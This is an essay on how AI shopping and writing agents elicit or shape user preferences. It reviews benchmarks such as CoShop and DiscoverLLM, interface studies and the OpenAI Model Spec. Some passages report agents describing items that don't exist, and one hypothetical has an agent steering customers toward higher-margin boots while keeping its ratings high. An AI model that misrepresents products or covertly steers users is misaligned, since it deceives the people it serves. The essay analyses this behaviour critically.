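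The count depends on what qualifies as a change of mind. Some users asked the assistant to explore one direction and then switched to another that it had also suggested. Kim and colleagues didn't count these cases because the users were browsing options that the assistant had laid out. This is reasonable, but the figure of four therefore covers only clear conflicts between requests. The sessions also averaged only about 15 minutes, and nobody asked the participants a week later whether they still liked what they had written.

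Even a count of zero reversals wouldn't show that users' preferences were independent of what the assistant offered. Suppose 100 people ask for a poem, and the assistant starts with a rhyming draft for 50 of them and free verse for the other 50. In each group, 40 people accept the form they are offered, 10 immediately ask for the other one, and nobody changes their mind afterwards. As a result, 80% of the first group end up with a rhyming poem, compared with 20% of the second.

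Counting reversals compares earlier and later moments in the same conversation, so it can't replace the two-conversation test, which compares similar people. People with fixed tastes can also change their minds often. A novice who has always cared most about staying upright might ask for shallow lugs, learn what lugs do, and then ask for deep ones, whichever agent she talks to.

Judging by the job-offer experiments, reversals would also be rare if people construct their preferences. If a slight leaning grows as a person thinks about her decision, she will sound more and more certain without contradicting herself.

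### When each view predicts best

The three views do best under different conditions.

| | Retrieval view | Construction view | Discovery view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | The person knows the options and what their features do | The options or the features are new to her | The options are new, but she reacts to them clearly |
| Trade-offs | One option is better on everything she cares about, or she settled the trade-off long ago | The options are close and she has never weighed one feature against the other | She can't state the trade-off but can live with each result |
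| Experience | She has made similar choices many times | She is choosing for the first time | She tries a range of options repeatedly |
| Feedback | She needs none | She gets none, or learns only about other people's answers | She learns from use whether an option suits her |

The retrieval column has the most direct support. Students with very different social security numbers still agreed that the keyboard was worth more than the trackball, and an agent could have asked for that ranking in almost any way and got the same answer. Preference reversals appeared where researchers had matched the bets so closely that changing how they asked could change which bet people preferred. The size of the effects in the casino and the highway problem is therefore good evidence for the construction view when options are close, but it doesn't show how often people face such choices.

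The evidence for the discovery column is thinner, mainly because experiments have tended not to let people experience the outcomes they choose. A bidder can learn from an auction price what other people think, and from a money pump that two of her answers conflict, but not whether she would enjoy the outcome, as she could from a day in stiff boots. Hoeffler and Ariely did let students hear the sounds they chose, but they compared each student's choices only with that student's later ratings. They didn't test whether students who had started differently came to agree on the best trade-off between noise and points.

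## Whether examples and explanations do what questions cannot

A novice who can't say what lug depth she wants might be able to after seeing two boots side by side or reading a paragraph about grip. Designers of recommender systems, programs that suggest things to buy, watch or read, have worked with this idea since the 1990s. Their studies with human participants mostly measure which methods people like. The most detailed results on which methods work date from 2026 and come from simulated users.

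### Reacting to examples

In example critiquing, a system shows a shopper a few items, she says what is wrong with them, and it uses her criticism to pick the next few. She might ask for something similar but cheaper. Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues (2012), in *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation*, describe early relatives of the method, such as Car Navigator and RentMe. They explain that designers developed example critiquing with the construction view in mind, although the aim of helping users "uncover hidden preferences" fits the discovery view better. The technology is obsolete because an agent built on a language model can take criticism in any words the shopper likes. The idea is still current, and CoPref's rule that examples add experience features is a version of it.

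Pommeranz and colleagues also ran three studies. In the first, 32 people, mostly students and researchers in information technology, expressed preferences about 27 holidays, which combined three locations, three kinds of accommodation and three types of trip. In one task, they ranked the options for each feature separately. In another, they started from a random holiday and changed one feature at a time until they reached their favourite, then did the same to find the holiday they liked least.

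For 34% of participants, the best and worst holidays had a feature in common. If people valued holidays by the weighted sum from the retrieval view, this could happen only when they didn't care about that feature, since the worst holiday would otherwise have their least favorite option for it. Some participants may not have cared, but others probably had preferences about combinations, like someone who loves camping in Scandinavia but would hate it on a city trip. An agent that asked about location and accommodation separately would miss such preferences.

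Participants found moving between holidays harder and less intuitive than ranking the options (they rated effort 3.0 against 2.0 on a seven-point scale). The researchers expected participants to know their holiday preferences already or to form them easily, so the experiment compares ways of expressing preferences more than ways of forming them.

In the second study, 41 people rated 30 songs and 30 pictures of famous people. They had to choose thumbs up, thumbs down or neutral, and could then add detail with stars, a facial expression and words. They added more detail about things they knew, owned or had an opinion on. The people with the least settled views therefore volunteered the least, and asking them for finer ratings probably wouldn't have helped. Saracay and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Bart Knijnenburg and Martijn Willemsen among the evidence that people lack confident preferences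 in areas they know little about.

In the third study, eight people tried four interfaces for finding a job. They liked seeing how changing the stated preferences affected which job offers were suitable. But they entered preferences for a fictional 35-year-old father, so they had no chance to find out what they wanted themselves.

More recent work has similar gaps. Mahmud, Berkovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding User Preferences for Interaction Styles in Conversational Recommender System*, had 139 people compare a brisk, task-oriented shopping dialogue with an exploratory one. People who found the exploratory dialogue enjoyable, useful and novel were more likely to prefer it. But both dialogues were scripted, and liking a style of conversation doesn't show that it would help someone work out what they want. The SalesBot project of 2023 came closer to testing this by measuring how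 much a sales agent taught shoppers, but Saracay and colleagues point out that its simulated shoppers could answer any question from the start, so they didn't need the teaching to know what they wanted.

### Three hundred simulated customers

CoShop, the benchmark that Saracay and colleagues built on CoPref, tests agents on users who do need help. It simulates 100 users in each of three domains, using data from the clothing retailer H&M, the film-rating site MovieLens and the book site Goodreads. Each user has one target item in a catalogue of about 27,000 to 39,000 items.

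The agent and the user talk for up to five turns, during which the agent can search the catalogue, ask up to 20 questions and show up to ten items. The agent then searches more thoroughly on its own and writes a report on five recommendations, from which the user picks one. The main measure is team accuracy, the share of conversations in which the user picks the target. The team fails if the agent leaves the target out of the report, or if the agent includes it but the user picks another item.

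The researchers warned the agents that some users would need examples or explanations as well as questions.

To find out how much the users' gaps matter, the researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the agent received the user's full preferences at the start. In the second, it had to learn them in conversation but could bring out any of them by asking. The third used ordinary CoPref users, for whom questions often aren't enough. Averaged over the three domains, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.3% in the first condition and 27.6% in the third. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% in the second and 27.7% in the third. No model exceeded 56% in any domain with CoPref users. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores don't show what the best current agents can do.

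The averages are also hard to interpret because some models failed for technical reasons on films and books, though the results for clothes are cleaner. Claude Haiku 4.5 ran out of room for text in 96 of 100 runs in each of those two domains when it had the user's full preferences. GPT-4.1-mini often kept searching without giving an answer, and it found the right book 83% of the time when it had to ask about the user's preferences but only 17% of the time when it already had them.

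| Team accuracy on clothes | Full preferences given | Questions can unlock everything | CoPref users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 55% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 70% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 86% | 68% | 42% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 84% | 56% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92% | 45% | 26% |
| Average | 94% | 64% | 39% |

### Conversation, preferences and reports

On average, accuracy on clothes fell by 30 percentage points when the agents had to learn preferences by talking, even though questions could have brought out every preference. It fell by about another 25 points when some preferences needed an example or an explanation. The agents' limited use of the conversation therefore reduced accuracy at least as much as the users' inability to answer did.

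Some of that limit came from how the models questioned users. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns, and it used a fifth of its questions to ask users to confirm something they had already said. One user wanted a simple black crew-neck T-shirt in a men's medium for under $30, with no hood, pockets or lining. When a floral design came up, GPT-5.2 asked eight questions in one message about whether the user was "still set on" these and other requirements. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller model that typically used all five turns, learned the largest share of users' preferences in every domain and had the best team accuracy on films and books.

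Saracay and colleagues emphasise that no agent explained technical features without being asked. This is partly because they told agents to keep messages brief, while the simulator gave credit only for explanations at least a paragraph long. A sentence such as "Deep lugs grip better in mud but add weight" would have received no credit, though it might be all a real novice needs.

The missing explanations also can't account for most of the gaps in users' preferences about clothes. Only about nine of the average shopper's 37 relevant features were credence features, so an agent that never explained anything could have brought out about 75% of her preferences with questions and well-described examples. The five models brought out between 31% and 54%. They showed users plenty of clothes but often described them by features the user had already mentioned. In 35% of GPT-4.1-mini's conversations,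 a user asked for more detail about an item and the agent only repeated itself. In 47% of its conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 described items that didn't exist.

Poor reports mattered less. With CoPref users, the five models included the target item of clothing in 47% of their reports on average, and users picked it in 39% of conversations, so users saw the target and chose something else in only about 8%. To find out why, the researchers asked simulated users to choose again from complete descriptions of the same five items. This helped gpt-oss-120b considerably but GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only slightly. When the researchers also gave users their full preferences, accuracy rose further. For every model except gpt-oss-120b, unformed preferences explained most of the gap between how often the report included the target and how often the user chose it.

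The three losses overlap, since an unformed preference can harm both the search and the final choice. A user who doesn't know that she wants a wide boot can't tell the agent to look for one, and can't recognise its advantage if one appears in the agent's report.

Missing the target also sometimes matters little, as when a shopper leaves with a nearly identical black T-shirt. Saracay and colleagues calculated a second score that gives credit for similar items. On this measure, the clothes users chose scored 83 to 92, depending on the agent, compared with 68 for a baseline that recommended random items from a basic search. The agents were better at finding something suitable than their team accuracy suggests.

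### Listing every feature

If the agents' examples failed because the descriptions left out features, fuller descriptions should help. In a test of this, the agents' descriptions were replaced during the conversation with automatically generated ones that mentioned every feature in the catalogue. GPT-4.1-mini's average team accuracy rose from 36% to 46%, and the share of preferences its users had formed rose from 44% to 61%. Accuracy for gpt-oss-120b rose from 19% to 30%.

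The simulator's rules almost guarantee this kind of improvement. A description that mentions every feature gives the simulated user more chances to form preferences, and she never gets bored or skips a line. The film catalogue has 92 features, such as whether a film involves time travel, so an agent that described ten films this way would give her up to 920 pieces of information.

Real shoppers have limited attention. Suppose the novice takes in at most eight facts about a boot, even from a description with 80. If she reads from the top, an agent that put the number of eyelets first and lug depth last would leave her with less useful information than an agent that mentioned only grip and weight. In their instructions for the agents, Saracay and colleagues warn that addressing every unclear feature at once "creates cognitive overload". They call their intervention crude and use it to argue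 that better communication could help even without better models. That argument is reasonable, but the ten-point gain doesn't predict how a long list would affect people.

Giving GPT-4.1-mini a user's purchase history lowered its accuracy from 36% to 24%, and its users formed fewer preferences. Providing the history had seemed more promising, because the designers had used it to decide which features the user could talk about. The agent may have relied on the history for answers and put less effort into the conversation.

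All these results depend on how accurately CoPref models people. In the clothes test, GPT-5.2 scored 84% with users who could answer any question and 56% with CoPref users. If most real shoppers, unlike CoPref's, can say whether they want a waterproof jacket before they see one, an agent's success with them might be closer to 84%. If they need several examples before they know what they want, or forget what they decided two turns ago, it could be below 56%. Simulated conversations can show how well an agent does if people follow CoPref's rules, but running more of them can't show whether people do.

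### Training a model to offer options

CoShop tests existing models, while DiscoverLLM also trains new ones. Kim and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on simulated conversations about 500 stories, 500 articles and 500 drawings. At each turn, two larger models wrote competing replies, and the reply that earned the higher reward from the simulator won. The small models first learned to imitate the winning replies, then learned from pairs of replies to favour the winner over the loser. Only Qwen had another round of training, in which it wrote its own replies and was rewarded for them directly.

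The researchers then tested the models on 100 new works of each kind, with five turns per conversation. Their discovery score leaves out intents that every tested model brought out and those that none did:

score = (intents this model brought out − intents all models brought out) / (intents any model brought out − intents all models brought out).

Suppose a user has 25 hidden intents about a story. All the models bring out the same five, at least one model brings out 20, and one model brings out 11. That last model's score is (11 − 5) / (20 − 5) = 40%, although it brought out 44% of the intents. The score is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't measure what share of her intents the user has discovered.

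| Discovery score | Stories | Articles | Drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 38.2 | 49.1 | 45.6 |
| Llama, instructed to help users discover intents | 37.7 | 43.6 | 40.0 |
| CollabLLM | 37.3 | 45.8 | 43.0 |
| Llama, imitation and paired replies | 42.4 | 49.0 | 51.6 |
| Qwen, untrained | 35.2 | 40.7 | 47.0 |
| Qwen, instructed to help users discover intents | 39.0 | 41.3 | 47.0 |
| Qwen, all three stages of training | 45.2 | 48.2 | 48.7 |

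Training helped in most cases, though Llama did not improve on articles. Kim and colleagues suggest that articles share conventions that a draft has to get right first, and that the trained model varied them too much. When the researchers asked for a finished work at the end of each conversation, no model, even after training, satisfied more than 39% of the specific requirements that at least one model had met.

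Instructing Llama to help users discover their intents lowered its score, by more than five points on articles and drawings. It mainly asked clarifying questions, which the simulated users couldn't answer. CollabLLM, a version of Llama whose training encouraged such questions, did worse than the original Llama for the same reason. Given the same instruction, Qwen offered concrete options, and its score on stories rose.

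The simulator's designers built in the result that questions don't help users who are unsure what they want, so it isn't evidence that questions fail with real people. A simulated user who wants an animal in her poem can't answer "What kind of animal?" however long she thinks. A real person might pause and say "a cat". Business students added nearly three objectives to their lists when researchers encouraged them to keep thinking, without showing them any examples.

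Constantly offering options didn't work well either. The version of Qwen that had only learned to imitate winning replies offered options or asked questions almost constantly, and it scored no better on stories than untrained Qwen. Untrained Qwen tended to keep revising a single draft instead. When a user was vaguely unhappy with the setting of a story about a fugitive, it made one small change after another. A trained version offered her three different directions, which helped her realise that she wanted a cyberpunk setting, and then worked that setting into the story. The better versions of Qwen both offered options and developed individual ideas, since a user may need to see an idea developed before she can discover what she wants from it.

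The trained Llama kept its lead when Kim and colleagues had different language models play the user and changed some of the simulator's settings, but in all these tests users discovered intents only when the assistant brought them up. A test with CollabLLM's own simulator is more informative because the user knows exactly which article she wants from the start. Untrained Llama's documents scored 0.239 for resemblance to the target article, and those of the version trained with DiscoverLLM scored 0.274. The versions that asked more questions did worse than untrained Llama here too. So part of the advantage of offering drafts may have nothing to do with unformed preferences, since people who know what they want can also find it easier to correct a draft than to describe the finished article.

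### Seventy-five people with writing assistants

Kim and colleagues then tested their approach on 75 people, whom they randomly assigned to one of three writing assistants: untrained Qwen, Qwen instructed to support discovery, or trained Qwen. Each person wrote a story, poem or personal essay over at least eight turns and rated the experience from 1 to 10.

Eighty-four percent of the trained assistant's users rated it 8 or higher, compared with 80% for untrained Qwen and 72% for the instructed version. The researchers report no significance test. The percentages suggest groups of 25, which would make the counts 21, 20 and 18 people. The trained assistant would then have only one more high rating than the untrained one, and even its lead of three over the instructed version could easily be chance. A study would need more than 1,400 people per group to detect a true difference between 84% and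 80% four times out of five.

Users of the trained assistant were already more satisfied after three turns, while the others caught up only with further work. The trained version also took no longer to use. These are practical advantages if they hold up in a larger study, but Kim and colleagues overstate the result when they write that the study "confirmed that simulated improvements transfer to real users". In the simulations, instructing Qwen to support discovery raised its score on stories by almost four points. Among real users, the instructed version had the smallest share of high ratings, and some complained that it "wasted time" before starting to write. Delay was not a drawback in the simulations, because the simulated users had no other demands on their time.

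The study measured satisfaction rather than whether people had learned what they wanted. Some comments suggest that the assistants influenced people's ideas. One person said the instructed assistant's options "triggered thoughts and ideas of my own", and another felt that the trained assistant "anticipated what I was thinking". The second person may have recognised an old wish, or adopted a suggestion so readily that it felt like their own. Other users found the trained assistant's options "overwhelming" or complained that it removed an idea they had only asked it to adjust.

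### Sliders and finished screens

Two interface studies from 2026 look more directly at wants that people don't express on their own. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) describes a writing tool that suggests ways to change a draft. The tool has a language model write several versions of the same text, finds the main ways they differ, and turns each into a labelled slider. For example, a writer could drag a slider to make an email warmer without first thinking to ask for warmth.

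Sixteen people used both DimSteer and a version in which they had to type their requests. They found DimSteer less mentally demanding and less frustrating, and felt about equally successful with both. They valued the changes the sliders offered, but 15 of the 16 didn't think they would have come up with those requests themselves.

That is strong evidence that people can use options they wouldn't have named, as long as their guesses about themselves are right. But they made those guesses after seeing the sliders, and people may be poor judges of what they would have thought of otherwise. The two tools also differed in effort, since dragging a slider takes less work than typing. Mallavarapu and Gu could have separated the effect of the suggestions from the effect of easier input by showing one group the list of suggested changes and having them type their requests. If a list with the word "warmth"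 on it worked as well as the slider, that would mean people needed only a reminder.

Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitive User Interfaces*, studied screens that an AI system designs for a particular task, such as planning an event. They showed ten people ready-made screens and asked what they would keep or change. The participants suggested 332 changes, often different ones for the same part of a screen. One wanted more detail inside each slice of a budget pie chart, another wanted a plain list instead, and a third had no use for the chart.

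The researchers had asked for changes, so the large number doesn't show that people would otherwise have been dissatisfied. Participants' reasons for usually not asking for changes are more informative. Some said that a polished design looked finished, so it didn't occur to them to change it. One said that after seeing a design, "my thinking converged on it". Another would have felt freer to make changes if the system had shown plain boxes first. Some knew what they wanted but didn't ask because they feared the system would redesign the whole screen.

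Examples can therefore get in the way of preferences as well as bring them out, as happened with the business students who left more of their own objectives off the list after seeing four samples. A novice who sees one handsome boot in an agent's first message may start deciding whether to buy it and never ask what else boots can do. She would probably learn more from two rougher examples that differ in grip and weight.

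Kim, Xia and colleagues then built screens containing questions, alternatives and rough sketches, and tried them with 12 people. They conclude that the screens brought out preferences users had not already formed, and that responses varied more between people than between tasks. Some people may like an agent to show its alternatives, while others may prefer it to wait until they ask. The first conclusion is harder to establish, because a request for a change looks the same whether the person has just formed the preference or recognised one they already had.

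### Asking again as a comparison

Neither the sweater survey nor any of these studies of people compares an example or an explanation with the simplest alternative, asking the same question again.

A researcher could recruit novices who can't say what lug depth they want and randomly assign them to three groups. One group would hear the question again and be encouraged to think about it, another would see boots with different lugs, and the third would read an explanation. If 60% of the first group and 85% of the second could then answer, about 50 people per group would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five.

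Counting answers wouldn't be enough, because people can say "5 mm" just to be polite. The novices should also walk up a wet hill in several pairs of boots and then choose one, without seeing their earlier answers. If examples or explanations do something that questions can't, the people who received them should more often choose boots that match their earlier answers. If all three groups matched equally well, the agent could have skipped the explanation and given people a little more time to think.

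## When an agent's help shapes what the user wants

If an agent helped to form a buyer's preference, her satisfaction can't by itself show that the agent served her well. Suppose the agent's examples and explanations work as its designers hope, and a novice leaves the shop able to say what she wants and pleased with the boots she bought. Designers usually count that as success, but she is judging the boots by a standard that the agent helped to set.

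### Two satisfied buyers

In one conversation, the agent asks the novice whether her legs get tired on long climbs. She remembers lagging behind on a school trip, decides that weight matters most and buys the light pair. In another, the agent asks whether she has ever slipped on wet rock. She remembers a friend's fall, decides that grip matters most and buys the heavy pair. A month later the shop asks her to rate her boots, and in both cases she gives them 9 out of 10.

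These invented figures add the ratings she would have given to the boots she didn't buy:

| | Light pair | Grippy pair |
|---|---|---|
| After the conversation about tired legs | 9 | 6 |
| After the conversation about wet rock | 5 | 9 |

The shop sees only the rating, which is 9 after either conversation. A 9 does rule out an agent that talked about wet rock and then sold her the light pair, because that would have earned a 5. But it can't show whether she would have been better off with the other conversation and the other boots.

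Training the agent to earn high ratings would not favor either conversation, so a small incentive could determine which one it has. If the shop makes $40 on the light pair and $25 on the heavy one, the agent could ask every customer about tired legs and its ratings would stay at 9. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Double Agents* uses its title to describe recommendation programs that help buyers while steering them on behalf of sellers. The article compares these programs to sales clerks, whose advice people find useful despite knowing it may be biased. But the novice can discount a clerk's praise for a boot more easily than a question about her legs.

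A few hikes might not expose a mistake either. In the earlier example, the chance of a bad slip on a wet day was 10% with shallow lugs and 5% with deep ones. After five wet days, 59% of the people in shallow lugs and 77% of those in deep lugs would not have had a bad slip. Records of falls would still be better evidence than ratings, because a broken wrist hurts no matter what the agent talked about. With enough buyers, the shop could measure the risk, but it still wouldn't know how much weight this buyer should carry to reduce it.

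### Displayed features and displayed ratings

An agent can influence what a user wants without being persuasive. In 2003, Gerald Häubl and Kyle Murray reported an experiment in which people shopped with a recommendation program. Other things being equal, a product attribute counted for more in people's purchases if the program included it. The effect could carry over to later choices made without the program.

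Someone with a settled trade-off between two attributes shouldn't change it because a program happens to cover only one of them. But a shopper might reasonably take an attribute's inclusion as a sign that experts consider it important, and that belief could last into later choices as easily as a new preference could. Telling shoppers that the program's attributes were picked at random would help separate the two explanations. Either effect can occur without anyone intending it. If a shop's database lists every boot's weight but not its lug depth, the shop's agent will talk about weight, and a novice may come to care about weight as a result.

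Ratings can have a similar effect. In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) ran three laboratory experiments on the predicted ratings that recommender systems display. In the first two, people rated television programmes immediately after watching them, and their ratings moved towards the displayed rating. Across the experiments, the shift grew linearly with the distortion in the displayed rating.

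A linear effect makes a system look more accurate than it is. Say a viewer would have given a programme 3 stars, and every extra star on display adds 0.3 to her own rating (an invented figure). If the system shows 5 stars, she gives 3.6. The system was wrong by 2 stars, but anyone who compares its prediction with her rating will find an error of only 1.4. In general, if each displayed star adds β to the viewer's rating,

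apparent error = (1 − β) × true error.

If the system then learns from her 3.6, its next prediction will build on its own mistake.

These viewers had already seen the programmes, so trying a product may not free people from an agent's influence. A boot that hurts is harder to misjudge than a television programme, though a stiff boot might not be. The effect also depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so they weren't just copying the nearest number. They may have taken the rating as evidence of the programme's quality, or as a guide to what counts as 4 stars. The second possibility would change the ratings they gave but not how much they enjoyed the programmes. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, write that recommendations have also influenced consumers' economic behaviour.

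The 2003 and 2013 experiments didn't involve language models. An agent that holds a conversation has more ways to influence people, since it can pick its questions, examples and wording for each user. Kim and colleagues concede that if users start with no direction and construct their intents in conversation, the assistant has "greater influence over what intents form". They didn't measure this influence in their user study, but some participants found the trained assistant's options "a bit standardised", and the researchers say the options in their simulations also lacked variety. An agent that offers the same few options everywhere could push many more people towards the same preferences than a clerk who likes light boots could in one shop.

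### Architects and archaeologists

Researchers who put prices on lakes and clean air faced this problem decades ago. In contingent valuation, they describe an environmental improvement and ask people how much they would pay for it. The answers can affect how much a polluter owes in damages. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, argue that people often have strong values about such things but no sum of money in mind.

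In a 1979 study, people compared deaths from 34 causes with a standard loss to society, which was $1 million for one group and $10,000 for the other. They said how many times greater or smaller each death was than their standard, and the two groups gave almost the same multiples. The first group put a death caused by alcohol at 0.91 times its standard and the second at 0.89 times, or $910,000 and $8,900. The groups agreed closely about which deaths were worse, so their answers reflected a view of how the deaths compared, but not of what each was worth in dollars.

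Gregory and colleagues conclude that people create such amounts while answering. They want survey designers to work as architects who build "a defensible expression of value", rather than as archaeologists "carefully uncovering what is there". Because there is no hidden figure to check the result against, they judge it by how people arrived at it. They say researchers should find out beforehand which aspects of the lake or forest matter to people, ask about those separately, and avoid questions that people won't answer. In one study of air quality, 35% of respondents either refused to name a price or said zero while expressing strong values on other scales. Researchers should also keep out irrelevant considerations, such as how much people detest the company that spilled the chemicals.

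Gregory and colleagues recommend combining the separate answers with multi-attribute utility theory, which can use the same weighted sum as the retrieval view. The retrieval view uses this formula to recover weights that a person already has, while an architect uses it to help the person decide what the weights should be.

A shopping agent could work the same way. It would first ask the novice what could spoil a day in the hills for her, then explain how a boot's grip and weight affect each of the things she named, and only then help her decide on a trade-off. It would not bring up which boots the shop wants to clear from stock.

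But a careful process can still have more than one defensible result. In the earlier illustration, the order of the agent's questions decided whether the novice wanted deep or shallow lugs, and she could have given sensible reasons for either. An architect might return to the subject the next day to give her a chance to recall considerations she had missed. She would want deep lugs if she then recalled all ten, but shallow ones if she missed just one of her four reasons for grip, because the figure she put on a bad slip would drop to about 1,710 g, below the 2,000 g at which deep lugs become the better choice. The process would make her choice less dependent on the agent's first question, but different good architects could still lead her to different choices.

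### Physicians who help to form a preference

The philosopher Douglas MacLean saw a danger in helping people construct their preferences, which Gregory and colleagues saw as a task to be done. In an unpublished 1991 paper, summarised by Slovic, MacLean considers informed consent in medicine. Patients once delegated authority to their physicians. In the newer model of shared decisions, the physician provides information and counselling, and the patient has primary responsibility for the choice. This model is supposed to respect the patient's autonomy and protect the physician from the charge of imposing an unwanted treatment.

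MacLean argues that this justification fails if the patient constructs her preference while the physician informs her, frames the options and asks for her answer. The physician can't then claim to have supplied only facts. Since physicians help to form preferences anyway, MacLean wants them to do it consciously and without domination. He offers no simple rules, but he thinks consent requires a more involved and interactive process than usual.

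One way to distinguish influence from domination is to ask how the patient can respond to the physician's influence. She is in a stronger position if she can question the physician's description of the options, hear another and take time before deciding. The novice has some of these powers when she talks to an agent, but she can't ask about a feature she doesn't know exists. She may also lack protections that patients have, such as an adviser with professional duties towards her. An agent working for a shop that needs to sell boots may have instructions she can't see.

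Slovic suggests that patients and physicians weigh reasons together until the patient has a rationale for her decision, which might protect her from regret. This is humane advice for someone who must live with a hard choice, but it makes satisfaction an even less useful measure. An agent that gives the novice good reasons for whichever boots she picked might raise her rating from 9 to 10 after either conversation.

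### Asking neutrally and adding little

A supporter of the retrieval view might reply that the architect and the physician both do too much. On this view, the agent should ask plain questions, add as little as possible and accept the answers, because saying less gives it fewer chances to steer the user. This advice is sound for shoe size, budget and waterproofing, where any sensible wording will get the same answer.

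Adding little is much harder for grip and weight, because the agent has to choose how to ask about them. In the highway problem, most people favoured the safer, more expensive programme when they chose between the two, but hardly anyone gave an answer that favoured it when asked to fill in a missing figure. Neither question contained an opinion or tried to persuade. An agent that asked both would have to decide which answer to follow, and that decision would add more than a little.

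Tossing a coin to decide whether to mention grip or weight first would make the agent even-handed across its customers, but each customer would still hear about one feature before the other. If the order settles what she wants, as it did for the novice who recalled fewer considerations the second time, the coin toss determines which boots she chooses.

When the agent says less, other things influence the user more. The novice who hears nothing about lugs may go by how chunky the soles look, or take the pair the shop has put at the top of the page. A reply that aims only to retrieve a preference therefore works when the user already has one, but any way of asking will influence a novice who doesn't.

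### Safeguards and their costs

If an agent can't avoid influencing people, it can at least make its influence weaker or easier to correct. The evidence for the following safeguards is mostly indirect, because it comes from studies of other questions.

An agent could balance its examples by showing a grippy pair of boots and a light pair and describing both by the same features. Gregory and colleagues cite a 1974 finding that people treat a minor attribute as more important when they know it for every option but have incomplete information about the other attributes. A shop that lists the weight of all its boots and the lug depth of only half would make weight seem more important for that reason alone. Filling in the missing lug depths would take the shop some work. Two examples that differ in grip and weight may also keep the novice from thinking about narrow toes, just as examples seem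 to have kept business students from thinking of their own objectives. She may feel less sure of herself too, since students who practised on hard choices in Hoeffler and Ariely's experiment were the least confident in their preferences.

The agent could also tell her why it mentioned a feature, whether because she brought up wet rock, because the shop lists the feature for every boot or because a manufacturer pays for the mention. Since the influence of displayed ratings depended on how reliable people thought the system was, a disclosure that lowers her trust should weaken the agent's influence, while one that makes the agent sound expert could strengthen it. She would also have more to read and no easy way to check whether the stated reason was the real one.

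There is better evidence for eliciting the preference a second time with a different kind of question. If the novice chooses the grippy pair, the agent can ask how much extra weight she would accept for that much grip. If she says 60 g but that pair is 100 g heavier, her answers conflict, which ten more choices between boots might never have revealed. The experiments on preference reversals show that such conflicts are common when options are close. But the question takes time, and a conflict doesn't show which answer is right. The agent would have to show her both answers, and she might be as dumbfounded as the people Kahneman confronted with their judgments about lives saved and lives lost. Agreement isn't conclusive either, because she may remember her first answer and make the second one fit.

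Easy revision would let her correct a choice after the conversation's influence has worn off. Most of the shifts in the job-offer experiments faded within a week, so giving her a week to return the boots should help with those. It would help less with influences that carry over into later choices, as in Häubl and Murray's experiment. Shops lose money on returned boots, and many buyers won't bother to send back a pair just because they like it less than they did. Revision is cheaper and easier before the purchase. Kim and colleagues recommend working in small steps and inviting the user's input before producing anything complete, because people find it hard to move away from a polished result. This approach can try people's patience, as it did for some participants in their study.

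Finally, the agent could let her stay undecided. In Gerasimou's experiment with gift cards, students who could put off a choice were more consistent when they did choose. An agent that accepts "I don't know" should likewise record fewer preferences that don't exist. But someone going hiking on Saturday needs boots by Friday. If she leaves the trade-off open, something else, such as price or the agent's default, will settle it. Borrowing or renting a pair, if a shop offers that, would let her put off the decision without cancelling the trip.

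Applying all of these safeguards to every feature of a boot would exhaust her. They are worth using mainly when she has no settled view and a lot depends on the answer. A researcher could test any of them by running the two-conversation test with and without the safeguard and checking whether it narrows the gap between what the two groups buy. The researcher should also check whether the safeguard pushes everybody towards the same boot, since that would narrow the gap too.

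### What developers tell their models

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions, so that they can use good judgment in situations the instructions don't cover. Two of the Spec's five underlying values are human agency and faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

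The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage of the Spec most relevant to unformed preferences. In it, OpenAI warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" puts its own judgment in place of the user's. OpenAI says the model should consider how the user might see things with more information or more time to think. If she might regret sending an angry email, for example, the model can raise that possibility and help her reflect. But it should not treat its guess about what she will conclude as "a decision the user has already made".

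Under this rule, an agent shouldn't order the heavy boots on the basis of a prediction that the novice will come to value grip. The passage is less helpful about the conversation itself. It treats the user's eventual decision as something that GPT might predict, but the novice's decision could depend on which considerations GPT raises first, and the passage gives no advice on how to choose or order them. The angry email is also an easy case, because most people would agree that it's wise to wait. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, similarly complains that the answers to many of the new examples are too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

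Mowshowitz reports that GPT should check with the user when it expects she might not endorse her request on reflection, or when it notices an opportunity she might want. It should also seek clarification as needed, and cover several readings of an ambiguous request if it can. This works for a user who can answer, but a novice asked how deep she wants her lugs is no better off than before.

A new subsection covers how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of people's preferences. Mowshowitz writes that GPT should use this context without overgeneralising from it or overriding the details of a request. That caution matters if the agent helped to form the preference it remembers. An agent that talked to the novice about wet rock in October might note that she prefers grippy boots, then in spring treat the note as independent evidence of her taste. If the note also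 recorded that she chose grip after a conversation about slipping, the agent would have reason to ask her again.

OpenAI wrote in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version, that it wanted models to avoid "steering users with an agenda". An agent that starts with weight because the shop's database lists it first may steer the novice without having an agenda. Shops that build on OpenAI's models can also direct their own applications within the company's boundaries. The Spec describes intended behaviour, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that the models people currently use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

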